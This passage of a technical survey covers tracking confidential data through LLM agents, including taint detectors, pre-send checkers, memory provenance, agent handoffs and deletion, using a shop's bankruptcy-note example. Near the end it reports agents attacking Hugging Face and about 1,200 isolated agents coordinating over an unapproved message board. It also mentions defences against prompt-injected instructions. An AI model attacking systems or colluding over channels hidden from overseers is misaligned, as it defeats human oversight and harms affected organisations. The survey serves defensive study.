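Suppose the shop runs the basic planner but has it record failed checks instead of blocking the calls. If the labels are correct and cover every channel, news of the bankruptcy can have reached only the places that received confidential data. In the first session, these are the carrier, the ticket system, the courier's inbox and the agent's memory, though the news actually reached only the last three. The labels rule out any system that the agent wrote to before it opened the record, but they can't rule out the carrier.

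This limit doesn't apply to channels without labels. FIDES makes no policy check when it queries the model, so its log of checks would omit the model provider, even though the provider also received the customer's record. If a script that the agent runs writes files that nobody declared as the tool's output, those files get no label.

The limit also depends on the first label, which Siddiqui and colleagues assume is correct. If a scanner misses the bankruptcy note and the system treats the record as public, the list of possible recipients will be empty, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that the bankruptcy information never left the database. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest giving unlabelled documents the most restrictive label. The courier would then appear on the list, along with every other recipient of data the agent produced after reading any unlabelled file.

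## Detecting copied, reworded and influential content

The online shop can use labels to list the places that news of the bankruptcy may have reached. To find out which of them received it, an auditor has to compare the customer's record with what the agent sent to each. Cai and colleagues' program NeuroTaint does this from the trace of a finished run. For each sink, it compares the source with the tool call's arguments in four ways. If none finds a match, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have made the call without the source.

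These invented texts from the refund case show what each stage can find:

| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Note in the customer's record (A1) | "Note, 12 March: customer declared bankrupt; refer payment plans to the insolvency office." |
| Ticket (A4) | "Refund for damaged parcel. Customer declared bankrupt on 12 March." |
| Email to the courier (A5) | "Could you collect the parcel without a fee? The customer is in financial difficulty." |

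### Four ways to match a source with a sink

The first comparison looks for a planted marker. When the database returns the customer's record, NeuroTaint adds a unique random code, κ, to the text. The score is

σ₁ = 1 if κ appears in the sink, and 0 otherwise.

If the agent pastes the whole record into the ticket, the code goes with it, and a match by chance is practically impossible. The match shows that text from that tool result reached the ticket, but the agent might have copied the code and the delivery address and left out the bankruptcy. An agent that writes its own summary has no reason to include the code. Cai and colleagues argue that a marker at the end of a document survives summaries that cut off the end, but the cut would seem to remove the marker. The shop also has to add markers before the agent reads the data, so it can't use them on last month's traces.

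The second comparison looks for shared wording. It finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of items that appears in both texts in the same order, and divides its length by the length of the shorter text:

σ₂ = |LCS(source, sink)| / min(|source|, |sink|).

A score of 0.15 or more counts as a match. The note and the ticket share "customer declared bankrupt", which is three of the ticket's ten words, so their score is 0.30. The note and the email share only one word in order, so their score is 1/13, or about 0.08.

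The formula doesn't specify whether to count words or characters. Almost any two English sentences would reach 0.15 if the software counted characters, and even counting words could produce false matches when the source is long. A full customer record contains many common words, and three of the email's 14 words in the right order would be enough. In one example, Cai and colleagues describe the overlap as "contiguous", so their software may require an unbroken run, which would avoid most of these matches. The software would still flag the carrier query in A3 if the customer's record also lists the tracking number. The shop can prevent that by treating only the bankruptcy note as the source.

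To find reworded content, NeuroTaint uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares the two lists, **e**, by the angle between them:

σ₃ = (**e**(source) · **e**(sink)) / (‖**e**(source)‖ ‖**e**(sink)‖).

The score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The usual threshold for a match is 0.60, but text the agent retrieved from memory has to reach 0.85. For example, NeuroTaint reports a match if the note and the courier email score 0.65.

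A long source weakens this comparison. If the bankruptcy note is one passage among twenty in the customer's record, the record as a whole is mostly about orders and addresses, and its similarity to the email might be only 0.3. The fourth comparison therefore splits the source into chunks *c*₁, *c*₂, … of a few sentences each and keeps the best score:

σ₄ = max σ₃(*c*ⱼ, sink).

With the note in its own chunk, the score returns to about 0.65. NeuroTaint also requires a "coverage" of at least 0.10 at this stage. If that means the share of chunks that match, one match in twenty chunks would be too few, and NeuroTaint would miss the email.

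### Asking a model whether the source mattered

If the agent asks the courier to waive its fee without giving a reason, all four comparisons should fail. NeuroTaint then replaces the source in the recorded history with a neutral text that fits the same place, such as "No notes on file". It prompts a language model with both versions of the history to judge whether the agent would make the same call in the second one. The model outputs yes or no with a confidence between 0 and 1, and NeuroTaint counts a "no" as evidence that the source influenced the call.

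At this stage, NeuroTaint has a model judge what the agent would have done and does not rerun the agent. In one example, Cai and colleagues describe NeuroTaint as re-querying the agent, but they only ask for a prediction in the prompt they print. They also warn that the model's self-reported confidence is not a calibrated probability.

Their formal definition of influence is more demanding than the question. Under this definition, the source influenced the call if, with the source neutralised, the agent would not have used the tool or would have used different arguments. Taken literally, this would count almost every source as an influence, because a model rarely writes exactly the same email twice, even from an unchanged context.

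Models are not very reliable at this kind of judgement. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites an accuracy of about 14% for the best language models at naming the decisive step on Who&When, a benchmark of failed agent runs. That task is harder than answering yes or no about a single source, and models have improved, but *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) reports that current models also often failed at a related task. Thirteen models read failed runs from a simulated online retailer, where agents issue refunds and cancel orders, and each model chose one step and proposed a replacement action. The researchers restored the retailer's systems to their state before that step, substituted the action and let the original agent continue. The best model's replacements raised the agent's success rate by 51.3 percentage points across 62 failures, so even with the whole trace to read, it often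 failed to find a change that would have altered the outcome.

### Running the agent again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that no reading of a finished trace can separate a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it. They want researchers to restore the moment before the action, change only the part of the history in question, and let the agent continue. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) writes the effect of an event *e* as

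Δ*U* = *U*(τ) − *U*(τ[*e* → ∅]),

where τ is the run, ∅ means that the event is missing, and *U* scores the result. For a disclosure, *U* can be the probability that the agent asks for the fee waiver.

The shop has to rerun the agent both with and without the note, because the original run is only one sample of what the agent does with the note. As a control, Canale and Soulis replay the agent's own action at the chosen step, let the agent continue five times, and subtract the success rate of these runs from the rate with the replacement. Suppose the shop's agent asks for the waiver in four of five reruns with the note and one of five without it. The difference is 60 percentage points, but with so few reruns, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about one time in five even if the note had no effect (Fisher's exact test).

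Restoring the earlier moment exactly is also hard. In one test, Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the saved state didn't include the position in the random number sequence. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The test used no language model. When an agent runs on a provider's model, the model is another source of variation, which the shop may be unable to control.

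The shop would also need simulated versions of its tools so that a rerun doesn't send the courier a second email. *CausalFlow* (2026) reruns steps when suitable software is available. Otherwise, it predicts the result, which brings back the problem of judgement.

*AttriGuard* (2026) reruns only the agent's next decision. Before each tool call, it queries the agent's own model again with an altered history in which outside text is less able to act as an instruction. If the model no longer proposes a similar call, AttriGuard blocks the original one. This avoids restoring any outside system, but AttriGuard is designed to detect hidden instructions, so the shop would have to change it considerably to follow a bankruptcy note. If the shop simply removed the customer's record from the history, the test would also flag every call that properly depends on the record, such as one that needs the delivery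 address.

### How NeuroTaint did on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own benchmark of 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, content from the source is supposed to reach or influence the sink. They ran each scenario five times with OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini as the agent's model, and counted a flow as detected if NeuroTaint reported it in at least three runs.

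NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921, meaning that about 92% of its alerts were correct, and a recall of 0.935, meaning that it found about 94% of the flows. F1, which combines the two, was 0.928. The comparison system was FIDES, the label-based planner from Costa and colleagues, with an F1 of 0.522. Recall depended on what evidence of the flow remained:

| Main evidence of the flow | Scenarios | NeuroTaint recall | FIDES recall |
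|---|---|---|---|
| Planted marker | 15 | 1.000 | 0.600 |
| Shared wording | 45 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| Meaning only | 85 | 0.882 | 0.471 |
| Meaning of one fragment | 15 | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| Influence on the action | 40 | 0.925 | 0.425 |

Ten of the 13 flows that NeuroTaint missed were in the "meaning only" group, and seven of those ten involved several rewordings. Each rewording can make the text less similar to the source, until the similarity falls below the threshold.

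The gap in F1 makes the comparison with FIDES look more conclusive than it is. FIDES is meant to enforce a policy while the agent runs. If an agent reads a restricted source and then writes to a sink, FIDES correctly treats the output as possibly affected, but TaintBench counts that as an error if the content didn't reach the sink. The FIDES implementation also looks weak. It raised no alerts for four of the 20 frameworks, which suggests a setup problem, and excluding them raises its F1 to about 0.58. It also missed 6 of the 15 word-for-word marker flows, which a system that follows the join rule should catch. The two systems were practically tied on InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two benchmarks built by other researchers, although those benchmarks measure whether an action was unsafe, not whether data flowed.

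The labels in TaintBench describe what each scenario was designed to do. If an agent ignores the source in a scenario designed to produce a flow, NeuroTaint can correctly report nothing and still be marked wrong. That probably explains much of the drop in recall, from 0.935 to 0.547, when Cai and colleagues replaced gpt-4.1-mini with the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. The 400 scenarios also share a common set of templates, so they provide less independent evidence than 400 unrelated scenarios would. They seem to be short as well, since the influence question used 457 tokens on average, while the failed runs in Canale and Soulis averaged more than 14,000.

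TaintBench's choice of sources also limits how well its results apply to the shop. Most of the sources are web pages, search results and documents containing text written as if an attacker had planted it. Such text often stands out from its surroundings, whereas a bankruptcy note in a customer record looks like the rest of the record. NeuroTaint may well work on confidential data too, since it compares texts in the same way whatever they contain, but TaintBench provides only indirect evidence of this.

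### When the topic is the same but the data did not move

The 200 scenarios without a flow fall into four groups. They produced the following false alarms:

| Kind of scenario | Scenarios | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and sink both occur, without a flow | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| Clean runs | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Source and sink share a topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| The model could know the content anyway | 6 | 1 | 3 |

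NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the source and the sink only shared a topic. Cai and colleagues describe these errors as cases near the decision boundary, but the software never distinguished a shared topic from a real data flow in this group. Its embedding comparison gives higher scores to texts on similar subjects, whether or not one came from the other.

Most texts that an office agent reads and writes in one session share a topic. For example, the shop's agent reads about a customer's delivery and then emails a courier about it. An email asking whether the courier offers discounts to people with little money might closely resemble the bankruptcy note, even if the agent took the question from a standard list.

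Cai and colleagues also raised the similarity threshold from 0.60 to 0.95 for "safe-control policies" without explaining what these are. If the term refers to the scenarios without a flow, NeuroTaint was less sensitive in the scenarios where an alert would count as an error, and its false-alarm rate could be much higher if the same threshold were used for all scenarios.

### How many alerts would be correct

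Half of the TaintBench scenarios contain a flow, but in everyday work the share is probably much smaller, and this changes what an alert is worth. If π is the share of source–sink pairs with a true flow, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, the share of correct alerts is

*r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π)).

If an auditor checked 10,000 pairs and 1% of them were true flows, NeuroTaint would find about 94 of the 100. At its false-positive rate on the whole benchmark, 8% (16 in 200), it would also raise about 792 false alarms among the other 9,900 pairs. About 11% of its alerts would be correct.

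In the two easier groups, NeuroTaint raised one false alarm in 180 scenarios. At that rate it would raise 55 false alarms, and about 63% of its alerts would be correct. But if a fifth of the harmless pairs share a topic and all of those trigger alerts, as such pairs did on TaintBench, only about 4% of its alerts would be correct.

The 1% is an assumption, and it may be far off for data that an agent uses constantly. An auditor can estimate the real figures by checking a random sample of pairs by hand, including pairs that NeuroTaint didn't flag.

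A second model could review the alerts. Cai and colleagues gave NeuroTaint's 203 alerts to several models and asked each one which actions to block as unsafe. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 correct alerts, while gpt-4.1-mini also rejected the false alarms but kept only 126 correct ones. Claude's result is encouraging, but the prompt included two hints that reviewers in a real office wouldn't have: that alerts could come from "topical-overlap" cases, and that the benchmark's markers stood for sensitive content. Even with no false alarms in 200 scenarios, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, if 1% of pairs were true flows, only about 38% of alerts would be correct.

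### FlowSeal: comparing texts before the agent sends them

NeuroTaint finds a disclosure after it has happened. FlowSeal, built by Shim and colleagues, compares texts earlier, when the agent is about to write or share something. Before the agent starts, someone registers the protected records, each with its owner and the people who may receive it. An interceptor, which is ordinary code between the agent and its tools, then handles each outgoing call in four steps:

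1. It extracts the recipient and the content from the call.
2. It lets the call through if the owner has approved the recipient, and blocks it if the recipient is on a list of forbidden ones.
3. For any other recipient, it looks up which protected records that recipient may not have.
4. It gives those records and the proposed text to a separate language model, which answers only SAFE or BLOCKED.

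In A5, the separate model would receive the bankruptcy note and the email to the courier. Its instructions are to block any text that reveals, confirms, denies, paraphrases or summarises a protected record, so it should block "in financial difficulty". The carrier query in A3 should pass if the shop has registered only the note. The separate model doesn't receive the agent's conversation, so a persuasive story there can't influence its answer. If the model blocks the email, the agent can rewrite it or ask the owner for permission.

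Shim and colleagues decided against comparing embeddings, arguing that similarity is a poor guide to disclosure when the output is short or structured differently from the record. They don't test this, but a one-word "Yes" to a question about the bankruptcy would have little in common with the note. NeuroTaint's recall of 0.882 on meaning-only flows shows that embeddings can work when the output repeats enough of the source's meaning, but the false alarms on shared topics show that they can also match texts when no data has passed between them.

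The attackers in FlowSeal's tests tried to get private records out of an agent through ordinary conversation and shared work. Depending on the type of attack, between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items leaked. On harmless tasks, agents with FlowSeal succeeded 72.4% of the time, compared with 75.9% for the best of five prompt-based alternatives. With 315 runs for each system, that difference could easily be due to chance. FlowSeal depends heavily on its comparison of texts. When Shim and colleagues made the checker approve everything, leakage under one type of attack rose from 0.5% to 24.9%, and when they made it block everything, no harmless task succeeded.

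The harmless tasks required no protected data, so the 72.4% doesn't measure whether FlowSeal lets an agent share what it should. In another test, the requests were legitimate and the data's owner was willing to consent. Agents with FlowSeal disclosed the data in only 32.7% of cases, compared with 61% to 86% for agents with four of the alternatives. Shim and colleagues attribute the difference to agents asking for consent less often. The low disclosure rate would be a serious drawback for a business that has to send medical or financial details to the right recipients every day.

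Shim and colleagues report that some reworded facts still got past the checker, especially inside longer sentences, and that it sometimes blocked harmless text because it mentioned a record by name. In one failed run, the agent disclosed a health detail that the checker couldn't match because nobody had registered it. In a smaller test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, leakage fell from 34.7% with an earlier defence to zero with the checker, but the test counted only verbatim disclosures, so it would have missed any reworded leaks.

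Scale could also be a problem because the checker receives the full text of the relevant records each time. That is practical with the three records in Shim and colleagues' worked example, but not with a database of 100,000 customers. The shop would have to limit the comparison to records the agent has read. Even then, each check sends the bankruptcy note to a language model again, which creates another copy for the shop to track.

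### Two copies of the same secret

NeuroTaint tests the influence of one source at a time. If an action needs two sources together, removing either one stops it, so NeuroTaint reports both. The test fails when either source would have been enough. If the agent asks for a fee waiver after reading about the bankruptcy in both the customer's record and an old ticket, removing either one leaves the other, so neither appears to have influenced the request.

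Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, measured how badly duplicated content affects removal tests. They studied calls to language models from real open-source programs and tried to identify which inputs each output used. When content was duplicated, removing one input at a time scored between 54.0 and 68.8, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Their method, also called Sightline, scored between 99.0 and 100.0. It reads the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next word, so a duplicate elsewhere doesn't hide the first copy.

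A model can read a passage without using it, so Xu and colleagues trained Sightline on labelled examples to tell the difference. When they set it to miss about 1% of true flows, it removed 44% to 66% of the false links that come from assuming that every input reached the output. The 1% is an average over calls similar to those used for calibration, so it doesn't guarantee the result in an individual case, such as one courier email. Sightline needs access to a model's internals, but for models that the researchers treated as closed, using an open model as a substitute worked about as well. Sightline covers a single model call, so tracking data through an agent's run still requires connecting its results across steps.

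Another solution is to remove sources in every combination and give each one its average contribution, known as its Shapley value. For the two copies of the bankruptcy, the action occurs if at least one copy is present. If the sources are added back in random order, the record and the ticket each come first half the time, and whichever comes first causes the action. Each therefore gets a value of 0.5, whereas removing them one at a time gives both zero. Ten sources have 1,024 combinations to rerun, so Shah estimates the values from a sample. On a synthetic model in which two steps acted together and a third did nothing, his method gave the two steps values of 0.44 and 0.45 and the third about zero. He has not shown that it works on real agents.

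### Known facts and missing actions

Matching texts doesn't reveal where a fact came from when the agent's model could have learned it in training. Suppose the bankrupt customer is a large company whose collapse was in the newspapers. If the agent mentions the bankruptcy to the courier, the sentence matches the note whether or not the agent got the fact from there. Rerunning the agent without the note could show that it would have written the same thing anyway, but not which source it used the first time. TaintBench has only six scenarios of this kind, too few to show how often NeuroTaint gets them wrong. For confidentiality, the source may matter less, because the courier could have read the same news.

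Disclosure by omission is harder to detect because both NeuroTaint and FlowSeal start from something the agent does. They can sometimes catch an omission that goes through a tool call. In Shim and colleagues' tests, an agent cleaning up a shared page of true and invented records could write the true entries to the page, and FlowSeal could compare them with the protected records. Leakage in these tests was 2.3% with FlowSeal, compared with 75.6% with one of the prompt-based defences. Suppose, however, that the shop's agent offers payment by instalments to every customer except this one, because of the bankruptcy note. A colleague who knows the usual offer could guess the reason, but there would be no message for either program to examine. The shop could find the omission by rerunning the agent without the note and checking whether it makes the offer, but it would first have to suspect that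 something was missing.

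## Tracking data across memory, sessions and other agents

Every text-matching method needs a source to compare against. When the shop's agent posts the solvency note in the staff channel (A7), that session's trace contains no customer record. An employee asks about customer 4417, and the agent searches its memory and finds a sentence about money troubles. The record behind that sentence is in the trace of another session, which ended a week earlier, just after the agent saved an ordinary note (A6).

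An investigator who has both traces can search the old one for the note's wording. This works if the memory returned the note unchanged and the shop kept the full text of last week's calls. With thousands of sessions and many similar notes, the search becomes slow and its results uncertain. Storing provenance with the note when the agent writes it is more reliable.

### Storing provenance with the note

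NeuroTaint does this with a graph. Each tool call is a node marked with its session, and the edges carry labels that identify the source. The graph would connect the two sessions of the refund in four steps:

1. When the agent saves the note, NeuroTaint writes the labels beside the text, in a metadata field of the same memory entry.
2. At the end of the session, it saves the graph and its list of labels to disk.
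3. When the next session starts, it loads both. When the agent retrieves the note, NeuroTaint reads the labels from the entry and attaches them to the text again.
4. It reports nothing until the agent reaches a sink. When the agent posts in the staff channel, NeuroTaint runs its usual tests on the post and the sources behind the labels.

The delay in the last step avoids false alarms, since an agent can retrieve a note and then ignore it. Girrens and Wang explain that SPA, the system that plans before it reads anything, also stores each result with its label and restores the label when a later request retrieves the result.

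NeuroTaint detected 28 of the 30 TaintBench scenarios in which data crosses between sessions or agents, while FIDES detected five. FIDES did badly because the tested version lost its labels when a session ended. NeuroTaint had its lowest recall of any of the 20 frameworks on Mem0, a popular open-source memory system, where it found seven of ten flows (0.70). Its recall was 0.90 on both LangChain's memory and Letta, which are also built around memory.

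Cai and colleagues don't say which three flows NeuroTaint missed on Mem0. They attribute misses across the whole benchmark to delayed retrieval and repeated rewording. But only two of the 13 misses were in the group that crosses sessions or agents, so at least one of the Mem0 misses must have had another cause. The recall of 0.70 on Mem0 is also imprecise because it is based on only ten flows, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.93.

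Labels in a metadata field are only as safe as the memory store. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) has each writer sign its entries so that later changes are detectable. A valid signature on the solvency note would show that the agent wrote it, but not what information the agent used to write it. MemLineage therefore also lists each entry's parents, the earlier entries that influenced it, with a weight for each one.

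### When a memory merges its notes

Many memory systems rewrite stored entries. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes how Mem0 does this. One model call extracts facts from new messages, and a second compares each fact with similar stored memories and decides whether to add, update or delete an entry. Suppose the memory contains "4417 prefers email" and the agent stores the solvency note. The model might combine them as "Contact 4417 by email and don't offer credit". This entry has two sources and no longer mentions financial difficulty, although a reader could guess it.

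The merged entry needs the labels of both notes, and software can easily lose them. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports such a failure in a memory system that its developers had turned into a product. The step that merged entries rebuilt their metadata from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including a count of the evidence behind each entry and a tag that another team relied on. The developers have since added an automatic test that fails if merging loses this information.

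Other designs separate a fact from its history. *MoM* (2026) keeps the current value of each fact on top of a ledger of where it came from and how it changed. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) replaces plain text with typed entries because plain text obscures the source and role of what an agent retrieves. Both report better results on memory benchmarks. Those benchmarks mainly test whether the agent answers correctly, so a system could do well and still lose track of who was allowed to see the answer.

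A memory usually also has a vector index, which stores an embedding of each note so that the agent can search by meaning. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) point out in *Forget the Lineage* that someone who obtains an embedding can often reconstruct much of the text, even though the embedding contains no words. The index entry is therefore another copy of the bankruptcy information and needs a link to the note it represents, or at least the note's labels.

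When an agent summarizes earlier summaries, a tracking system needs a rule for which items to record as the new summary's parents. Ameur and colleagues compare two. The cautious rule, which they call sound, records everything the model had in its context when it wrote the memory. This misses nothing that passed through the context, but the lists grow quickly. The other rule records only the three items whose embeddings are closest to the new text, a guess that keeps the list short but can miss a source.

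Ameur and colleagues measured this growth on LoCoMo, a set of very long conversations between two people. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B, summarised each session and extracted facts from it, with a few earlier memories in its context. Under the cautious rule, each memory was traced to an average of 181.5 original messages. For the shop, such a record would list 180 messages, most of them about parcels, as possible sources of a sentence about late payment. This is another form of label creep, and it accumulates from session to session.

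### Three links in a row

The bankruptcy reaches the staff channel in three hops: from the record to the note, from the note into the second session, and from there to the post. If the software links each hop correctly with probability 0.9, and errors at different hops are independent, it recovers the whole path with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

or about 73%. Longer chains do worse:

| Hops | Whole path recovered at 0.90 per hop | At 0.99 per hop |
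|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 73% | 97% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |

Storing an identifier with the note makes the middle hop almost certain, which raises the figure for three hops to about 81%. The other two hops still depend on judging whether one text came from another.

Real errors may not be independent. If somebody turns off content recording for a day, for example, all the links made that day fail together. The software recovers 90% of whole paths if the same paths fail at every hop, and 70% if no path fails at more than one hop. A partial path is also useful. If the software links the post only to the memory entry, the investigator still learns when the agent wrote the note and can read that day's traces.

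Lowering the standard of evidence for a link recovers more paths but also adds false ones. MemLineage keeps a link only if its weight reaches a threshold. Ouyang and Hou simulated a chain in which the first link had a weight of 0.9 and each later link had 70% of the previous link's weight. The fifth link weighs about 0.22, so a threshold of 0.30 keeps the first four links but drops the fifth. They conclude that a system allowing five hops needs a threshold of 0.10 or less. The simulation shows how a threshold that works for one hop can fail for five, but it doesn't measure how fast real links weaken, because Ouyang and Hou chose the weights.

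Nobody seems to have good figures for complete provenance chains. None of the benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' survey tests such a chain, and the survey lists provenance in memory and among several agents as open problems.

### Handing work to another agent

Suppose the shop's agent delegates the courier email to a sub-agent with the instruction "Arrange a free collection; the customer is in financial difficulty." The sub-agent's trace starts with this instruction, where a user's request would normally be. If the shop's software treats users' requests as public, it will label the instruction public, and the sub-agent can send it to anyone.

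The shop can prevent this because it runs both agents. The software that starts the sub-agent should pass on the instruction's labels and an identifier for the model call that produced the instruction. The sub-agent's answer also needs labels, because it goes back into the first agent's context and an answer such as "Fee waived on grounds of hardship" discloses nearly as much as the instruction did. In the AgentLeak tests, agents often passed each other data that the task didn't need, so these messages matter at least as much as the final answer.

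A handoff to another company's agent is harder. If the courier firm has its own agent, the two agents might communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google that lets agents find each other, delegate tasks and exchange messages. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), neither A2A nor the Model Context Protocol passes on the limits a person set when consenting to the use of their data, or the limits on what the delegating agent may do. The companies also have to negotiate how to classify data because they share no system to enforce a common rule. Data marked "confidential" may be open only to the refund team at the shop but to all 400 employees at the courier firm.

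A2A allows extensions. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) lists four official examples for version 1.0.1, released in May 2026, including one called Traceability, and finds that none addresses governance. The shop and the courier firm could agree on their own extension with a field for labels. The courier's agent would still have to read the field, act on it and copy it to whatever it writes next, and the shop couldn't check any of this from its own logs.

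The shop therefore has to treat a message to an outside agent as a sink. It can check the labels before sending and log the exact text, but it can't follow the data after that. To be careful, the shop can give each reply the labels of everything it sent in that exchange, since the reply may repeat some of it. Otherwise, information about the bankruptcy that was labeled confidential when it left the shop can be labeled public when it returns. MemLineage treats messages from agents on machines outside its control as external, its least trusted class. That guards against false or malicious content, but it doesn't show whether a reply contains the shop's own secrets.

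### Channels missing from the diagram

The shop can carry labels only along channels it knows about. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes how the agents coordinated through a shared message board that nobody had approved. According to the summary of METR's findings in Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board.

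The 1,200 agents were meant to be unconnected, so a tracker based on the intended design would have reported no data passing between them. We can't infer from this incident how often office agents find such channels, but it shows how large an unrecorded channel can become.

This also happens less dramatically in ordinary systems. Suppose the shop also has a warehouse agent that reads tickets. Information about the bankruptcy can reach it through the ticket from A4, even though the two agents never message each other. The shop's diagram probably shows the ticket system as a tool both agents use, and nobody thinks of it as a connection between them.

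Records made outside the agents can help find these channels. The shop can search the operating system's log for any host or file that more than one agent uses, and compare the results with its diagram. This search will miss exchanges that happen entirely within an external service, such as two agents editing the same online document through different accounts, unless the service shares its audit log.

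### Deleting the original

Suppose the customer's bankruptcy ends and the shop agrees to delete all mention of it. An employee removes the note from the customer database, but the ticket, the sent email, the memory note, its index entry and the message in the staff channel remain. If the shop recorded their provenance, it can look up everything that came from the database note. If it didn't, it has to search every store for references to the bankruptcy, however they are worded. Deleting the database note's identifier and links first would make the other copies harder to find.

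Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, tested what happens when a system deletes only the original record. They stored an invented secret in an agent's memory, had software summarise the memory, deleted the original record, and then asked the agent for the secret. Qwen2.5-7B gave it correctly in about two thirds of cases, and never in matching runs where the memory had not contained it.

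The summary in this test was the original records joined together, so it still contained the whole secret. The two-thirds figure therefore measures how reliably the model answered in the required format, and some replies that contained the secret counted as failures because of their format. The more informative test removed the complete secret but left its three parts in separate records, along with a public rule for combining them, so a search for the complete secret would have found nothing to delete. Three models reconstructed the secret in 62% to 99% of cases.

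When Saleh and colleagues deleted or rebuilt every summary whose recorded sources included the deleted record, recovery fell to zero. Their benchmark records every source perfectly, which a real memory system may not. They also tried a filter that stops an agent from writing exact copies of a deleted secret back into memory, but it doesn't remove copies that are already there. The shop would need both methods, since an agent that finds the old ticket could store the bankruptcy again the next day.

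Ameur and colleagues built Linera, a system that doesn't have to find the copies. It encrypts each memory with a key that it calculates from the keys of the memory's parents. To forget a message, Linera permanently destroys its ability to calculate that message's key. Every memory derived from the message then becomes unreadable, even in old backups.

They planted 71 invented secrets, such as door codes, in the LoCoMo conversations and had the system forget them. They then checked what someone with all the stored files and the current keys could recover:

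| Method of deletion | Secrets recovered, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| A separate key for each memory | 67 |
| Linera, with guessed parents | 13 (the topic only) |
| Linera, with everything in the context as parents | 0 |

Separate keys helped little because the model had copied the exact secret into another memory in 60 of the 71 cases. In a smaller test of ordinary deletion, all 35 secrets remained in unused parts of the database file. The vector index had only marked its entries as deleted, and the researchers could use those entries to identify 26 of the 35 secrets, each from a list of 100 similar sentences. They also found that deleting a memory in Mem0 version 2.2.1 copies its text into a history table.

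Complete deletion can destroy a great deal of harmless information. If a memory derives from *f* messages and the system forgets a random share *p* of all messages, the probability of losing the memory is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*f*.

If 1% of messages are forgotten (*p* = 1%), a memory based on four messages has a 4% chance of disappearing, and one based on 100 messages has a 63% chance. The measurements were close to the formula's predictions. Forgetting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it worked on four messages at a time without seeing earlier memories.

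The damage is partly repairable. Ameur and colleagues scored the agent's answers by how many words they shared with the correct ones. With whole-session summaries, the score fell from 27.8 to 13.8 after the system forgot 1% of the messages, and returned to 27.9 once the model had rewritten the lost memories from the surviving messages. Writing memories from short passages is simpler and makes their provenance more precise. But the model then copies secrets word for word more often (in 68 of 71 cases instead of 60), so this approach helps only if the system also deletes the memories derived from deleted messages.

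Most existing products and research don't go this far. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes defining deletion as removing the content and every message derived from it, with provenance kept for each message. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, finds that research on forgetting deals almost entirely with removing data from a model's weights. It also notes that ChatGPT users have to delete saved memories, chats, files and data in connected apps separately. A customer of the shop has even less control, because the agent's notes about them are in someone else's account.

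## Estimating who can hold the data afterwards

A customer who asks the shop to delete its notes about a bankruptcy may also ask who has already seen them. To answer, the shop must use its record of the agent's actions to estimate downstream exposure, meaning the people and systems that could obtain the data, or something derived from it, after the agent acts.

### Four questions about each destination

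The shop needs to ask four questions about every place the agent wrote to, and different records answer them. For the courier email (A5), the answers are:

| Question | Record that can answer it | Answer for A5 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent send something? | The trace, the gateway log or the mail server's log | Yes, one email |
| Did it carry the data? | The email's text, compared with the customer's record | Yes, reworded |
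| Who could read it at the destination? | A list of people with access while the copy was there | The three people who share the mailbox |
| Who read it or passed it on? | The destination's log of opened and forwarded messages | Unknown, because no log is available |

An organisation can know where its data went for months before it knows exactly what the data contained. In March 2025, a former contractor to the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority uploaded to ChatGPT a spreadsheet with over 12,000 rows about a housing programme for flood victims. iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* reports that the authority disclosed this more than six months later, when analysts were still checking the file row by row and had found data on up to 3,000 people. The authority also said it had "no evidence" that a third party had accessed the data,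 but iTnews points out that such access could be hard to monitor in a public AI tool.

Answering the third question requires an access list for the right period. Today's list leaves out an employee who could open the ticket last month but has since changed jobs.

### Counting readers in the refund case

Suppose the shop checks the ticket, the staff channel and the courier's mailbox shortly after the agent's post in the channel (A7):

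| Place | People who could read it | People logged as opening it |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | 40 staff | 6 |
| Staff channel | 200 members, including those 40 | 55, including 4 of the 6 |
| Courier's mailbox | 3 | No log available |

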